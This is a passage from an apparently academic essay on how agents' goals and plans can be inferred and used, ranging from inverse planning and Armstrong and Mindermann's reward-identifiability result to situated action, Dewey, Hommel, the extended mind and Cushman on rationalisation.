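A small calculation shows that the problem goes deeper than borderline cases. An agent stands in a corridor with A to its left and B to its right, and its goal is one of the two. Working out which from its steps is an example of inverse planning, which means reasoning back from actions to the goals that would have led to them. Suppose that the chance of each action is proportional to

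exp(b × value)

where a step towards the goal has a value of 1 and a step the other way has a value of 0. The number b measures how reliably the agent pursues its goal. At b = 0 it moves at random. If b = 2 and the goal is A, the chance of a step to the left is

exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

Suppose an agent steps left with probability 0.88 if its goal is A and 0.12 if its goal is B, and we start by thinking the two goals are equally likely. After one step left, the probability that its goal is A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. After a second, it is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.98.

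Now consider an agent whose goal is B but whose b is −2, so that it systematically acts against its goal. Its chance of stepping left is

exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 1 / 1.14 = 0.88

This is the same as before, so we can't tell the two explanations apart by watching the agent's steps in this corridor, however long we watch. If we think at the start that b is as likely to be −2 as 2, whichever the goal, the probability of goal A stays at 0.5 even after a hundred steps to the left. We reached 0.98 only because we assumed that b was positive. If we thought that one agent in a hundred was perverse in this way, we could never be more than 99 per cent sure of the goal.

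We could tell these two agents apart by putting both A and B on the left, because the first would usually step left and the perverse one right. But rearranging the corridor doesn't always help, because an agent that wants to avoid A and systematically acts against that wish will head for A wherever we put it.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result. They call what an agent would do in every situation its policy, π. A reward function, R, represents what the agent wants by giving a score to each action in each situation. A planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. To explain a policy, an observer has to find a planner and a reward function such that

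p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. Even someone who knew what the woman would do in every situation could therefore not rule out any account of what she wants. The same limit applies to machines built to learn what people want by watching them. Whatever such a machine then did, some reward function that fits all its observations would make the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

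Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Such a program contains everything needed to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Three silly explanations come close to this limit. Applied to the woman, they are:

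- She wants nothing, and just does what she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she then does, and she always does what she wants.
- At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she then does, and she always does what she least wants.

Given the policy, each of the silly explanations takes only a few more lines of code. The second treats her much as the joke treats the lectern. A sensible explanation has to specify her mistakes and how large they are, including how far an irrelevant number would change what she would pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is therefore longer than the silly ones, though they don't prove this. They do prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation produces another that fits the policy equally well and is about as simple. So we can't use simplicity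 to decide whether the woman wants her letter to arrive or dreads it.

The test for real patterns doesn't help us choose between this last pair of explanations, since both make the same predictions and are about equally short. But the intentional stance gives us a reason to prefer one of them, because taking that stance means starting from the assumption that people are roughly rational and want the sort of things they ought to want.

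### What else an observer needs

Armstrong and Mindermann call starting points like these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone can't provide them. People must share some of them, or they wouldn't agree as often as they do about one another's preferences and mistakes. In the corridor, it was enough to assume that b is positive. That assumption works less well when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who puts off a tax return every evening for a month will seem not to want to finish it. We can judge what she wants better if we also know about procrastination and how strongly it affects her.

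Even the experiments with spoiled food need an assumption of this kind, that rats don't want food that has made them ill. A rat that wanted to be ill, but always acted against its wants, would also press the lever less. Nobody takes this possibility seriously, but how often the rat presses the lever doesn't rule it out.

Evidence about goals can also come from inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, think from his manner that his hand is even better, and want to flatter him with a big win. Her call is consistent with either motive. If we could see her thinking as a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour,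 and whether it calls when those chances are good or when they are poor. But we would also have to be sure that the part labelled "chance of winning" represented that chance, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

A defender of the interpretation view may say that perverse agents aren't a real alternative, because an agent that reliably reaches A simply has A as its goal. Suppose, though, that the agent in the corridor is a robot. An engineer opens it and finds that it compares its position with B, works out that it should go right, and sends the signal to motors that someone has wired the wrong way round. When she swaps the wires, it goes to B. She now has good reason to say that B was its goal all along, which she couldn't have learned by watching it go left. A follower of Dennett could count the robot's behaviour after the repair as part of the pattern, but the pattern would then include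 the results of changing the robot's internal parts.

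## Can an agent act sensibly without a plan to carry out?

The robot with the crossed wires had a goal but no plan, whereas STRIPS worked out every step before Shakey moved. In the 1980s some researchers came to think that people mostly act without working out the steps first, and that psychologists and engineers had been wrong to look for a plan behind everything people do on purpose.

The most influential version of this argument is Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a doctoral thesis based on research at Xerox in Palo Alto, which she turned into a book in 1987. She accepts that people make plans, but denies that a plan determines what they then do.

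### What a plan leaves out

Suchman starts by pointing out that plans are vague. A shopping list leaves out which aisle to try first and how to choose between two brands of beans. Someone could write a longer list, but the shopper would still have to match the new entries to the shelves.

Suchman doubts that adding detail could ever make everything explicit. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel once asked his students to write down a short conversation and, next to it, what the speakers had understood by it. The more exact he told them to be, the harder the task became, until they complained that it was impossible. Suchman thinks the speakers had no list of assumptions in their heads, however long, for the students to write down, because each explanation produced more to explain.

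Suchman thinks vagueness suits plans well, since nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will have to act, whereas designers of planning programs regard it as a fault. She calls action that depends on those circumstances "situated action". She says people often don't know quite what they want until they come across it, and then regard it as what they were after all along. The woman's remark about bread would be an example.

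This is a good argument that a plan is never enough by itself to produce an action, but it doesn't show that plans have no influence. Bratman's traveller had only a partial plan, yet it ruled out some invitations.

### A photocopier with a plan

Suchman also filmed first-time users of a large photocopier that had a computerised help system. She gave them jobs that she had seen beginners struggle with. Some worked in pairs, so they told each other what they thought was going on.

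The help system first asked users what they wanted to copy and how. It used the answers to select a plan, then displayed its instructions a few at a time. The designer assumed that anyone who followed the instructions was carrying out the plan. But the copier could not detect what people said or what was printed on a page. It registered only certain changes, such as a closed cover, paper in a tray or a choice on the screen. After each change, the program started from the last step of the plan and worked back until it found an unmet requirement.

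This often worked well. When one pair decided to repeat a job at a smaller size, the copier skipped the instructions for placing the document because the cover over it was still closed.

It worked badly for several pairs who wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. They first had to make a loose copy, page by page, using a part of the machine called the Bound Document Aid. They had to open the aid, lay the document on the glass and slide a smaller cover across the document, but they mistook the whole aid for the cover.

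| What the pair did | What the copier registered | Next instruction on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the aid | Aid open | Put the document on the glass and slide the document cover over it |
| Put the document on the glass and closed the whole aid | Aid closed | Open the aid |
| Opened the aid again | Aid open | Put the document on the glass and slide the document cover over it |

The two users could repeat this loop indefinitely. In conversation, a new instruction usually implies that you followed the last one correctly, and when the screen changed, one user concluded that they must have closed the cover. A repeated instruction means either that you have to do the same thing again or that you made a mistake. But the copier repeated its instruction because the users had undone an earlier step. Suchman says this kind of loop doesn't occur between people, so the users had no reason to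 suspect it.

One user concluded that the copier was supposed to do the next part itself, and waited. Another pair wanted to know why they were back at the same screen, but when they asked for help, they got an explanation of the screen. Some users got past the problem by repeating the step and finding the smaller cover.

Users also sometimes mistook normal operation for a fault. One pair who wanted five copies found only one and thought something had gone wrong, but that one was part of the loose copy the plan required. The copier had detected nothing unusual, so it offered no remedy.

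A clearer message might have prevented the loop, but Suchman would expect other problems instead, because the copier detects so little of what a human helper would see and hear. Her recordings make this plausible for machines of that kind. They are weaker evidence about what guides people, since the users had expectations, such as five copies in the tray, and judged their progress by them.

### Navigators in Micronesia

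Suchman begins the thesis by contrasting two sailors, an example she takes from the anthropologists Thomas Gladwin and Gerald Berreman. The European navigator charts a course before he sails and spends the voyage trying to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before responding. The navigator from Truk (now Chuuk) in Micronesia starts with only a destination. He steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. At any moment he can point to the island he is heading for, but he can't describe his course.

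Later research showed that this is wrong about Micronesia. Gladwin himself spent time with navigators on the nearby atoll of Puluwat, and in *East Is a Big Bird* (1970) he described the elaborate knowledge they learned over years. Edwin Hutchins analysed it further in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). The navigators divide the horizon by the points where particular stars rise and set, and memorise which points to steer by for each voyage.

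The navigators keep track of their progress using a third island, off to one side and usually out of sight. When the canoe leaves, this reference island lies under one star point. As the canoe moves, the island's direction shifts backwards along the horizon to the next star point, and then the next. Each shift completes one stage of the voyage. The navigator thinks of the canoe as standing still while the islands move past it. He therefore has a course before he sets off, and a way of representing a place he can't see.

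So the example no longer shows people crossing the open sea without a plan. Hutchins's book also casts doubt on the European half of the contrast. He studied a US Navy ship whose crew had charts but, near land, took new bearings every few minutes to find out where they were.

This is less of a problem for Suchman's general claim. She says that all action is like the Trukese navigator's, however much people plan it, and a star course doesn't specify how to handle a change of wind. But the example now supports only the modest version of her view, that sailors need both a course and constant attention to the sea.

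### A penguin chased by bees

A computer program may be a better example of action without a plan, because we can check exactly what it contains. Philip Agre and David Chapman described one in *Pengi* (1987). Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin runs through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it, but this also changes the maze.

A conventional planner would give every block and bee a name and a position and work out a sequence of moves, which might be useless by the time it was ready. Pengi instead picks out things by their relation to the penguin, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I'm pushing", and its rules use these descriptions. For example, if a bee is chasing the penguin, the penguin runs away. When the bee gives up, another rule takes over. If a different bee starts chasing the penguin, it becomes "the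 bee that is chasing me" and the same rule still works.

Suppose the penguin flees down a corridor, comes to a block with a bee on the far side, and kicks the block. The program responded first to the chase and then to the block. It never put those steps in order, though a spectator might think that the penguin had planned an ambush.

### Are there still symbols inside?

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, argue that Pengi relies on symbols more than its designers think. They define a symbol as a pattern inside a system that designates something, so that the system can use the pattern to affect the thing or be affected by it. The system must also be able to tell whether two patterns are alike and behave differently depending on the result. Pengi's "the bee that is chasing me" meets this definition even though it refers to different bees at different times, as the ordinary phrase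 "that bee" does.

They make the same point with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a pile of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One of their programs keeps a list of unfinished goals in memory and can solve the puzzle without looking at it. If someone else moves a disk partway through, the program can't carry on. Another program looks at the pegs before each move and finds the largest disk that isn't yet where it belongs. If a smaller disk is in the way, it makes moving that disk its goal, and so on until it finds a disk it can move. It moves that disk, then looks again. This program can carry on after any interruption, and it uses symbols throughout.

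Vera and Simon report that beginners at the puzzle often use something like the program that looks. As they improve, they tend to plan more and start to think in terms of moving whole piles. So skill doesn't always replace planning with immediate responses, although it may in driving.

In her 1987 book, Suchman says that a canoeist may plan a route down rapids from above, but once in the current will "effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. Vera and Simon also object that abandoning the plan could be fatal. In their view, a sensible canoeist chooses a rough route that avoids the worst rocks, deals with any immediate danger, and then returns to the route. They add that most plans are strategies, in which each action depends on what the person finds at the time.

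Suchman's answer, developed in the 2007 edition of her book, is that she never meant people to choose between planning and acting, because making a plan is itself something people do in particular circumstances. The thesis supports this, since she lists plans there among the things people draw on when they act. Elsewhere, though, she says that plans don't determine what people do, and readers understandably took this to mean that plans make no difference.

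In *Situated Action*, a reply to Vera and Simon's paper with the same main title, Clancey (1993) says that research on situated action doesn't reject planning or representations. He argues that Vera and Simon confuse symbols that people write, read and interpret, such as the words of a recipe, with things inside an organism that a scientist describes as a code. Biologists describe DNA as a code, for example, but the organism doesn't read its DNA and find a meaning in it. A model made of symbols can therefore describe what a brain does without describing what is in it. Clancey also thinks that Vera and Simon's definition is too broad to explain much, because it covers vending machines, cats and people.

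Vera and Simon are right about Pengi, I<br>

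## If plans do not dictate actions, what are they for?

Suchman's canoeist studies the rapids from above even though no plan could cover every wave, so she presumably finds planning useful. It may help her in the way the American philosopher John Dewey had described more than sixty years earlier. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argues that people use goals to organise what they are already doing.

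### Making a target

According to Dewey, people threw and shot things before they had anything to aim at. They liked some of the results and started to throw with those in mind. Then they made targets, because throwing at a target is more effective and more interesting. Dewey calls such a goal an end-in-view, meaning a result that someone foresees during an activity and uses to direct the rest of it.

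Dewey calls the end-in-view "a means in present action", because thinking of the harbour helps a sailor to steer now. This reverses the usual order, in which steering is the means and reaching the harbour is the end. The harbour also marks the point at which the sailor will have to start doing something else, such as unloading.

On this account, goals can change because people form them partly by finding out what they can do. A wish to fly is a daydream until someone works out how she might do it with the means available, as people did by studying how birds stay up despite being heavier than air. Then it becomes a goal. Similarly, the woman with the letter might have begun with a vague wish to be in touch with her sister, which became the goal of posting a letter because she had paper and a stamp was cheap. At the locked door, she might decide to telephone instead.

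Dewey thinks treating goals as fixed does harm, because a person set on one result overlooks the others, just as a finger held close to the eye can hide a mountain. That is a good reason to be ready to revise our goals, but it doesn't show that people usually do.

A supporter of the inner-cause view can accept much of this. The sailor's arrival can't guide his steering because it hasn't happened yet, but the thought of arriving can, and that thought may well be a state inside him. Dewey goes further and claims that the goal itself takes shape during the activity.

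### Directions to the subway

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) develop a similar idea. Their program Pengi did not use plans, but they think that many activities need them. They contrast two ways of using a plan. One is to run it like a computer program, with a simple device that carries out the steps in order, without understanding them, and hands control back to the planner if something goes wrong. The other is to treat the plan as a communication, which the agent has to interpret in the circumstances and uses as one resource among others in deciding what to do.

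The trouble with the first way is that a new plan may be a good idea even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose you are going to the kitchen to fetch a pen. A planner could include a test for a closed kitchen door, but nobody could list every possible opportunity in advance, such as a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen. They compare a device that makes a new plan only after a failure to a driver who changes direction only after hitting something. They think that talk of "executing" plans, which they trace to Miller and colleagues' book, has made the first way seem inevitable, and they prefer to speak of "using" plans.

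Their main example is a walk of about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station. Three people who didn't know the area found the station using only the directions in the first column of this table.

| Directions | What the walker had to work out |
|---|---|
| "left out the door" | The door in question is the front door of the building. |
| "down to the end of the street" | She should keep walking the way she is now facing. "Down" doesn't mean downhill, and she may have to go round slush or rubbish. |
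| "cross straight over Essex" | This street must be Essex Street, although there is no sign near the crossing. She also has to judge when it is safe to cross. |
| "then left up the hill" | This means the Avenue de Lafayette, the only hill in sight from that corner. To reach it, she has to go right for a moment to get round a fence. |
| "take the first right" | A driveway or the entrance to a car park doesn't count. She can cut through the car park if she sees the turning ahead. |
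| "it'll be on your left" | She has to recognise a subway station. |

The missing sign bothered the walkers, but they all went the right way. Agre and Chapman argue that nobody could complete the second column, just as Garfinkel's students could never finish explaining a short conversation. The directions can be short because the walker will be standing in the street when she needs them. "The hill" is clear enough at a corner with one hill in view, but it would mean little to someone reading the directions at home.

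They found something similar in recordings of people playing arcade games together. When one player said "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left straight away. She might wait until she reached a doorway, or turn right first to kill a monster that would have shot her in the back. If the only possible turn was to the right, she might assume her partner had mixed up the words, and turn right. Neither player thought of this as disobeying.

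With three people on one route and no comparison group, we can't tell how much the directions contributed. But the example illustrates how a plan could help someone a great deal without specifying most of what she does. Agre and Chapman add that following your own plan is much like following someone else's instructions. This is plausible for someone puzzling over a note she wrote to herself last month, but less so for the woman who decided five minutes ago to post a letter, because she doesn't have to work out what she meant.

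### Plans as things that people make

People can also pass a plan round, copy it and argue about it. Suchman's *Plans, Scripts, and Other Ordering Devices*, a chapter in the 2007 edition of her book, treats plans as artefacts. She argues that seeing a plan as a specification for what comes later keeps us from asking how people produced it or what work they do to relate it to events. She recommends studying how people put particular plans into material form, use them and dispute them, and what effects this has at different times and places.

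A hospital rota, for example, doesn't determine who turns up, but staff need it to tell who is missing. A manager draws it up from last month's version and a list of holidays. Nurses swap shifts, and someone writes the changes in by hand. If there are too few staff one night, everyone consults the rota to find out who should have been there.

A theory of what makes a single person act could easily overlook these uses of a plan. But we can't explain why one nurse gets out of bed on the morning of her shift just by knowing how her ward uses its rota.

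*A situated action view of the role of plans and planning* reports an experiment that looked more directly at what plans do for the person acting. In it, 35 university students with different levels of programming skill designed and debugged programs (debugging means finding and correcting mistakes). Plans affected program design, to an extent that depended on the student's skill, but the experiment detected no effect on debugging. Planned and improvised actions contributed about equally to design, whereas students debugged mostly by responding to what they found.

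The study concludes that these findings refute Suchman's tendency to play down plans. They do count against the view that plans make no difference, but Suchman can accept that students used plans as a resource in designing programs, and she would expect the result for debugging. With only 35 students, the experiment could also have missed a small effect on debugging. A better conclusion is that a plan's usefulness depends on the task. A programmer starting a new program has to choose some structure for it, but it is hard to plan how to correct a mistake before you know what it is.

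### Dinner with friends

In *GOALIATH*, the psychologist Bernhard Hommel proposes a mechanism in which several influences of different strength compete to select an action. The sentence "She was out to post a letter" suggests that a single goal controlled her walk, but Hommel doubts that goals work this way.

The theory starts with how people learn to do things on purpose. Suppose a baby's hand closes on a cup by accident. The baby's brain links the movement to its effects, including features such as "grasp" and "cup". Hommel calls this linked set an event file. Later, activating these features also activates the movement, so the child can grasp a cup intentionally.

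An adult has thousands of event files, and many of them may suit the occasion. She could pick up a cup with her right hand, her left hand or, if necessary, a foot. The files that match the active features compete, and the best match tends to be selected. Hommel uses the term "selection criteria" for the features that influence this competition. They can come from hunger, from a lasting need for company or achievement, or from an instruction, and their strength changes over time. If anything counts as the person's goal, it is the whole set of active criteria, and these may conflict.

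In Hommel's example, someone who is hungry and wants company hesitates between making a meal and joining her friends at the cinema, and ends up inviting them to dinner. Hommel gives no formula for this, but invented numbers can show how it could work. Suppose the criteria have strengths of 6 for food, 5 for company and 3 for avoiding effort, and each option's score is the sum of the strengths of the criteria it meets.

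| Option | Criteria it meets | Score when she is hungry | Score after a large snack (food falls to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook for herself | Food | 6 | 1 |
| Go to the cinema with friends | Company, little effort | 8 | 8 |
| Invite friends to dinner | Food, company | 11 | 6 |

When she is hungry, she chooses dinner with friends. An observer might say that her goal was to give a dinner, but giving a dinner is not one of her criteria. After a snack she chooses the cinema, although she wants company just as much as before.

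Hommel also rejects the idea, suggested by the image of crossing the Rubicon, that competition between possible actions ends when someone decides. In one experiment, participants knew which response to make before a signal appeared, but they still responded faster if the signal was on the same side as the response. In a second experiment, alternative destinations kept affecting people's hand movements long after the hand had set off. So deciding on a movement doesn't completely shut out the alternatives, though the same may not be true of larger decisions, such as choosing a holiday.

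Hommel still thinks that people have inner states that guide their behaviour, and he cites evidence that they represent the effects of an action before they act. For example, when participants could make pictures of faces appear by making a particular movement, brain areas that respond to faces became active before they moved. He acknowledges that this activity might be a by-product. But he rejects the assumption that each goal we name corresponds to one coherent thing in the head.

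A theory with many criteria of adjustable strength can explain almost any choice after it has been made. To test it fairly, researchers would have to change the strength of a criterion, for instance by feeding people beforehand, and predict the result. The experiments with spoiled and plentiful food did this for one criterion at a time, but *GOALIATH* is about what happens when several compete.

If Hommel is right, much of the evidence about goals also has a problem. Participants in laboratory experiments usually press keys because a researcher told them to. Their own needs and interests give such goals little support, so participants may have to make a special effort to keep the goals active. In *Aims in Education*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, Dewey similarly distinguishes aims that belong within an activity from aims that other people impose from outside. Experiments that use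 imposed aims may reveal more about how people follow instructions than about how they pursue their own goals.

### A notebook for a memory

People often keep part of a plan outside their heads, in lists, notes and sketches. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that such records can literally be part of a person's mind.

Clark and Chalmers describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and goes there too. They say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If she believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, then he believed it before he looked. Their principle is that if we would count something as part of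 someone's thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

They don't think just any piece of paper qualifies. Otto always has the notebook with him, easily finds what he needs in it, and trusts the information, which he accepted when he wrote it down. A shopping list that the woman uses once and throws away would not obviously meet these conditions.

Clark and Chalmers write mainly about beliefs, but their argument extends naturally to plans. Suppose that Otto writes "Thursday: museum, then lunch" in his notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. If someone secretly changes "Thursday" to "Friday", Otto will go on Friday. An external plan can therefore count as a cause by the same test as an inner one, which is whether changing the plan changes what the person does.

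Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa developed the main objection, which is that something can influence a mind without being part of it. Dewey's sailor steers by the stars and would steer differently if they were in different places, but nobody thinks the stars are part of his mind. Adams and Aizawa add that notes, unlike thoughts, have meaning only by convention.

Clark and Chalmers can reasonably reply that the stars don't store anything the sailor once learned and accepted. The point about meaning is harder to answer. But the tool view doesn't depend on the outcome, because Otto can plan with his notebook whether or not it is part of his mind. The important question for the tool view is how much of his plan would be left if he lost the notebook.

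### Is this more than a looser plan?

Many of the examples so far would not trouble Bratman, whose plans also have gaps.

Keestra (2014), in *Sculpting the space of actions*, describes how the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie has built on this. In her account, a general intention formed in advance leads to a more specific one, which combines the general intention with what the person perceives and knows how to do. Below that, motor intentions guide the movements themselves. Keestra imagines an opera singer who flies in for a single performance of a *Don Giovanni* set among drug dealers in Harlem. He knows the part well, but some of his usual moves would be wrong in this production. He can study the stage directions and form intentions to avoid those moves, and a short rehearsal connects these intentions with the actual stage.

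Engineers have built a similar program. *DiPRA* (2009) describes a simulated thief that must find treasure in a 19-room house while escaping from guards. One layer of the program, inspired by Bratman's work, contains beliefs, goals and plans. A plan activates a sequence of basic skills, which adjust the thief's movements to its surroundings and sometimes depart from the planned course. *DiPRA* reports that the program did clearly better than approaches without intentions.

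So the tool view adds little to Bratman's view if it only means that people fill in the details of their plans as they go along. The two views differ more on other points.

| | Bratman | Tool view |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a plan settle in advance? | The main commitments, with gaps to fill later | Often no more than that |
| What is a plan? | A state of mind made up of intentions | Anything that helps the agent organise what she does, in her head or outside it |
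| How does it affect action? | It rules out conflicting options and raises questions about means | The agent interprets it together with everything else she has to go on |
| When does the agent reconsider? | Seldom, unless she has a good reason | Continually, according to Agre and Chapman |
| What happens to the goal? | It usually stays the same while she works out the means | It may change as she finds out what is possible |

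Bratman disagrees most sharply with Agre and Chapman about when to reconsider a plan. Agre and Chapman give a plan the same weight as a scratch pad, a string round the finger, the arrangement of someone's equipment and her feelings. If Bratman's traveller treated her decision to go to Daytona Beach like this, she would have to reconsider it whenever someone mentioned Poughkeepsie, and neither she nor anyone else could rely on her. Agre and Chapman's account fits a holiday much less well than it fits their own examples, which are mostly short walks and fast games, where the circumstances matter more than earlier decisions.

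Hommel's theory has a similar gap. He reports strong evidence that people who say they are committed to a goal do better at achieving it, especially when the task is difficult, but he says psychologists lack an explanation of how commitment works. He suggests that the criteria someone is committed to become part of how she represents herself, and so stay active. A supporter of the tool view could add that people also commit themselves with outside help, such as by buying tickets or telling their friends. Even so, Bratman better explains why it is useful to treat a question as closed.

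The two views also lead us to expect different things when goals change. Bratman allows people to drop a goal for a good reason, so a changed goal is not by itself evidence against his view. Dewey's view requires that acting help shape people's goals. To test this, researchers could have some people work on a task, give others the same information without the task, and then ask everyone what they would like to achieve. Dewey's view predicts that the groups will differ even if both know the same facts, while Bratman's gives no particular reason to expect a difference.

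In the research that *GOALIATH* draws on, people learn what effects their movements have and can later use those effects to select a movement, so acting gives them new possible goals. In Bem and McConnell's study, people who wrote essays changed their opinions without noticing, which suggests that doing something can change what people favour. But an opinion is not a goal, and neither finding shows someone replacing one goal with another because of what she was doing.

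The views also differ on what a plan contains before someone uses it. If its content depends partly on the setting, the same thought should be a different plan in a different street. Agre's directions seem to work like this, since "the hill" means whichever hill the walker can see from the corner. Bratman could reply that she intended all along to go up whatever hill she found there. To test this reply, a researcher could show people pictures of several possible corners beforehand and ask which street they would take at each. If their answers matched what they later did at the real corner, this would suggest that the plan already had definite content. If they could tell which street to take only once they were there, the tool view would be more convincing. Neither the three walks nor the recordings of arcade games include such a comparison.

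Researchers can also take away resources people use to plan. *Restricting Manipulations Within a Device Space* (Davies, 1992) studied ten professional programmers and ten students. In the first experiment, the participants wrote a short program to average a series of numbers, with or without repeating strings of five random digits at the same time. The repetition took up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while doing something. It more than doubled the students' errors but had no significant effect on the professionals'.

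Davies suggests that experts put unfinished pieces of a program on the screen and keep returning to them, so they need to remember less. Alternatively, they might just have more working memory available. To test this, he ran a second experiment with an editor that didn't let people go back to a line once they had finished it. He expected the professionals to do worse than the students if they relied on the screen, but to cope well if they merely had more memory.

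The editor significantly affected the number of errors across the two groups. But this overall difference doesn't show that experts depend on the screen more than beginners do, and anyone who can't go back to correct a line is likely to leave more mistakes. A more informative test would be to switch off the screen halfway through and ask the programmers what they were about to do next. If they could say, the plan was in their heads and the screen only helped them carry it out, as Bratman would expect. If they didn't know until they saw the code again, part of the plan was on the screen.

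## Can a reason invented afterwards shape later actions?

The programmers in Davies's experiments could decide what to write next by looking at what they had already written. People may use their past behaviour in a similar way. Suppose the woman who set out to post a letter persuades herself that she went out to buy bread. The next morning she goes out to buy bread because she now thinks of it as something she does. Her false explanation of the first walk would then have helped to cause the second.

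Cushman argues that rationalisation is largely for shaping later actions. The journal published his article with commentaries by other researchers and his reply.

### What a jump can teach

According to Cushman, instincts, habits and social norms influence behaviour without any reasoning about results. Evolution, past rewards and the experience of earlier generations have shaped these influences, so they usually push people towards useful actions. An instinct to recoil from snakes therefore carries information about snakes. A person can't use this information in that form to plan, because planning requires beliefs and desires. But she can ask which beliefs and desires would have made recoiling rational, and then adopt them.

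Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes sees one and jumps back. She might conclude from her jump that snakes are dangerous. Believing that snakes shoot crossbows would explain the jump equally well, so a sensible conclusion has to depend on what was plausible beforehand. Cushman thinks that people draw such conclusions through something like the inverse planning used earlier to work out an agent's goal in a corridor.

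Some invented numbers show how this could work. At first she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that snakes are dangerous. She then treats her jump as if it came from someone who knew the answer, and who would jump with probability 0.9 if snakes were dangerous and 0.1 if they were harmless. The probability that they are dangerous becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.79

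If she had given the crossbow theory a chance of one in a million, it would still have a chance of less than three in a million.

Like the infant who pulls back from a drop, she is wrong about why she acted. But her new belief lets her do things the instinct doesn't, such as checking the long grass before a child plays there.

Habits are a harder case because people form habits and desires from the same rewards, so a man who habitually eats cake learns nothing by concluding that he likes cake. Cushman answers that a habit can include a step that helps achieve a goal, even if the person has never thought of it that way. A tennis player who has often won points at the net may run there after every serve without thinking. If she explains this as an attempt to catch her opponent off balance, she has a new goal to plan with, and could practise a serve that gives her more time to reach the net.

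Cushman calls the wider process "representational exchange", which means translating information from the form one system uses into a form another can use. It also happens in the other direction, as when a route someone once had to work out becomes a habit. He compares this with arithmetic, where most people know 25 + 25 by heart but have to work out 26 + 52. Remembering is quicker, but a rule covers sums they have never seen, so it is useful to have some information in each form.

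### Excuses

People learn nothing from many of the reasons they invent. In a commentary, Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe a newspaper seller who hands a customer, Dana, 20 dollars in change instead of one. She tells herself that a man who can't count shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he once sold her a damp paper, so she keeps the money. If she had seen another customer do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

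Dana finds her excuse before she acts, and might have returned the money if she hadn't found one. So a reason can be a mere excuse and still affect the act it excuses. Ellis and Schwitzgebel add that arguing with someone like Dana is frustrating, because if you refute her reason, she finds another.

In his reply, Cushman distinguishes self-serving rationalisation, which makes people look good, from self-benefitting rationalisation, which improves their later reasoning. He accepts that the first kind exists and often does harm. Tierney and Uhlmann mention evidence that people who rationalise their hiring decisions discriminate more by gender while considering themselves more objective. Cushman also accepts that we do not yet know how often the self-benefitting kind occurs.

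### A fiction about what?

Cushman calls the products of rationalisation useful fictions. Veit and colleagues, a group that includes Dennett, ask what is fictional about them. If people have nothing like beliefs before they rationalise, Cushman comes close to denying that beliefs exist, which he doesn't want to do. If they do have something like beliefs, it is unclear why the results should count as fictions. Veit and colleagues would say that the woman who jumped already had a rudimentary belief, because she behaved as if snakes were dangerous. Her explanation is wrong about the mechanism but describes a real pattern in her behaviour. By giving it, she turned the belief into an opinion, a sentence that she is prepared to stand by and that influences what she later says and does.

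Cushman mainly answers the more radical suggestion that people don't reason and only talk as if they did. A person adjusting a thermostat often works out the likely results of different actions and chooses between them, which the thermostat doesn't do. This is a good answer to that suggestion, but Veit and colleagues don't need to deny that people reason. They and Cushman can agree that before the woman explained her jump she could only recoil, and that afterwards she could also warn a friend. It matters less whether we call the earlier state a belief.

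### More accurate or more predictable?

In *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy* (2020), Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka doubt that rationalising makes people's beliefs truer. They imagine a man who walks his dog along the road and avoids the river, partly because of impulses he is unaware of. He concludes that he must be afraid of the river. The next day, he has both the impulses and the new fear. He avoids the river more strongly than the fear alone would explain, so he concludes that he must be even more afraid. If this continues, he could end up terrified of a harmless path.

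The snake calculation has the same weakness. If the woman counted a second jump as new evidence, her probability would rise from 0.79 to 0.97, though she had learned nothing more about snakes. She could avoid this by remembering that both jumps had the same source, but a person who mistakes an instinct for a judgement is unlikely to do that.

Stanford and colleagues also report that people think a child left alone is in more danger if the parent has gone to meet a lover than if the parent has gone to work, even when the child's situation is the same. These people are fitting their beliefs about danger to their moral views. Stanford and colleagues suggest that this has a different advantage, because people whose beliefs, values and actions fit together are easier to predict and so make better partners.

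Cushman accepts predictability as a further benefit, and the two proposals are compatible. In both, an explanation is useful only if it affects what the person does next. If the dog walker says he fears the river but then walks along it, his explanation doesn't help other people predict what he will do.

### Do people come to like what they chose?

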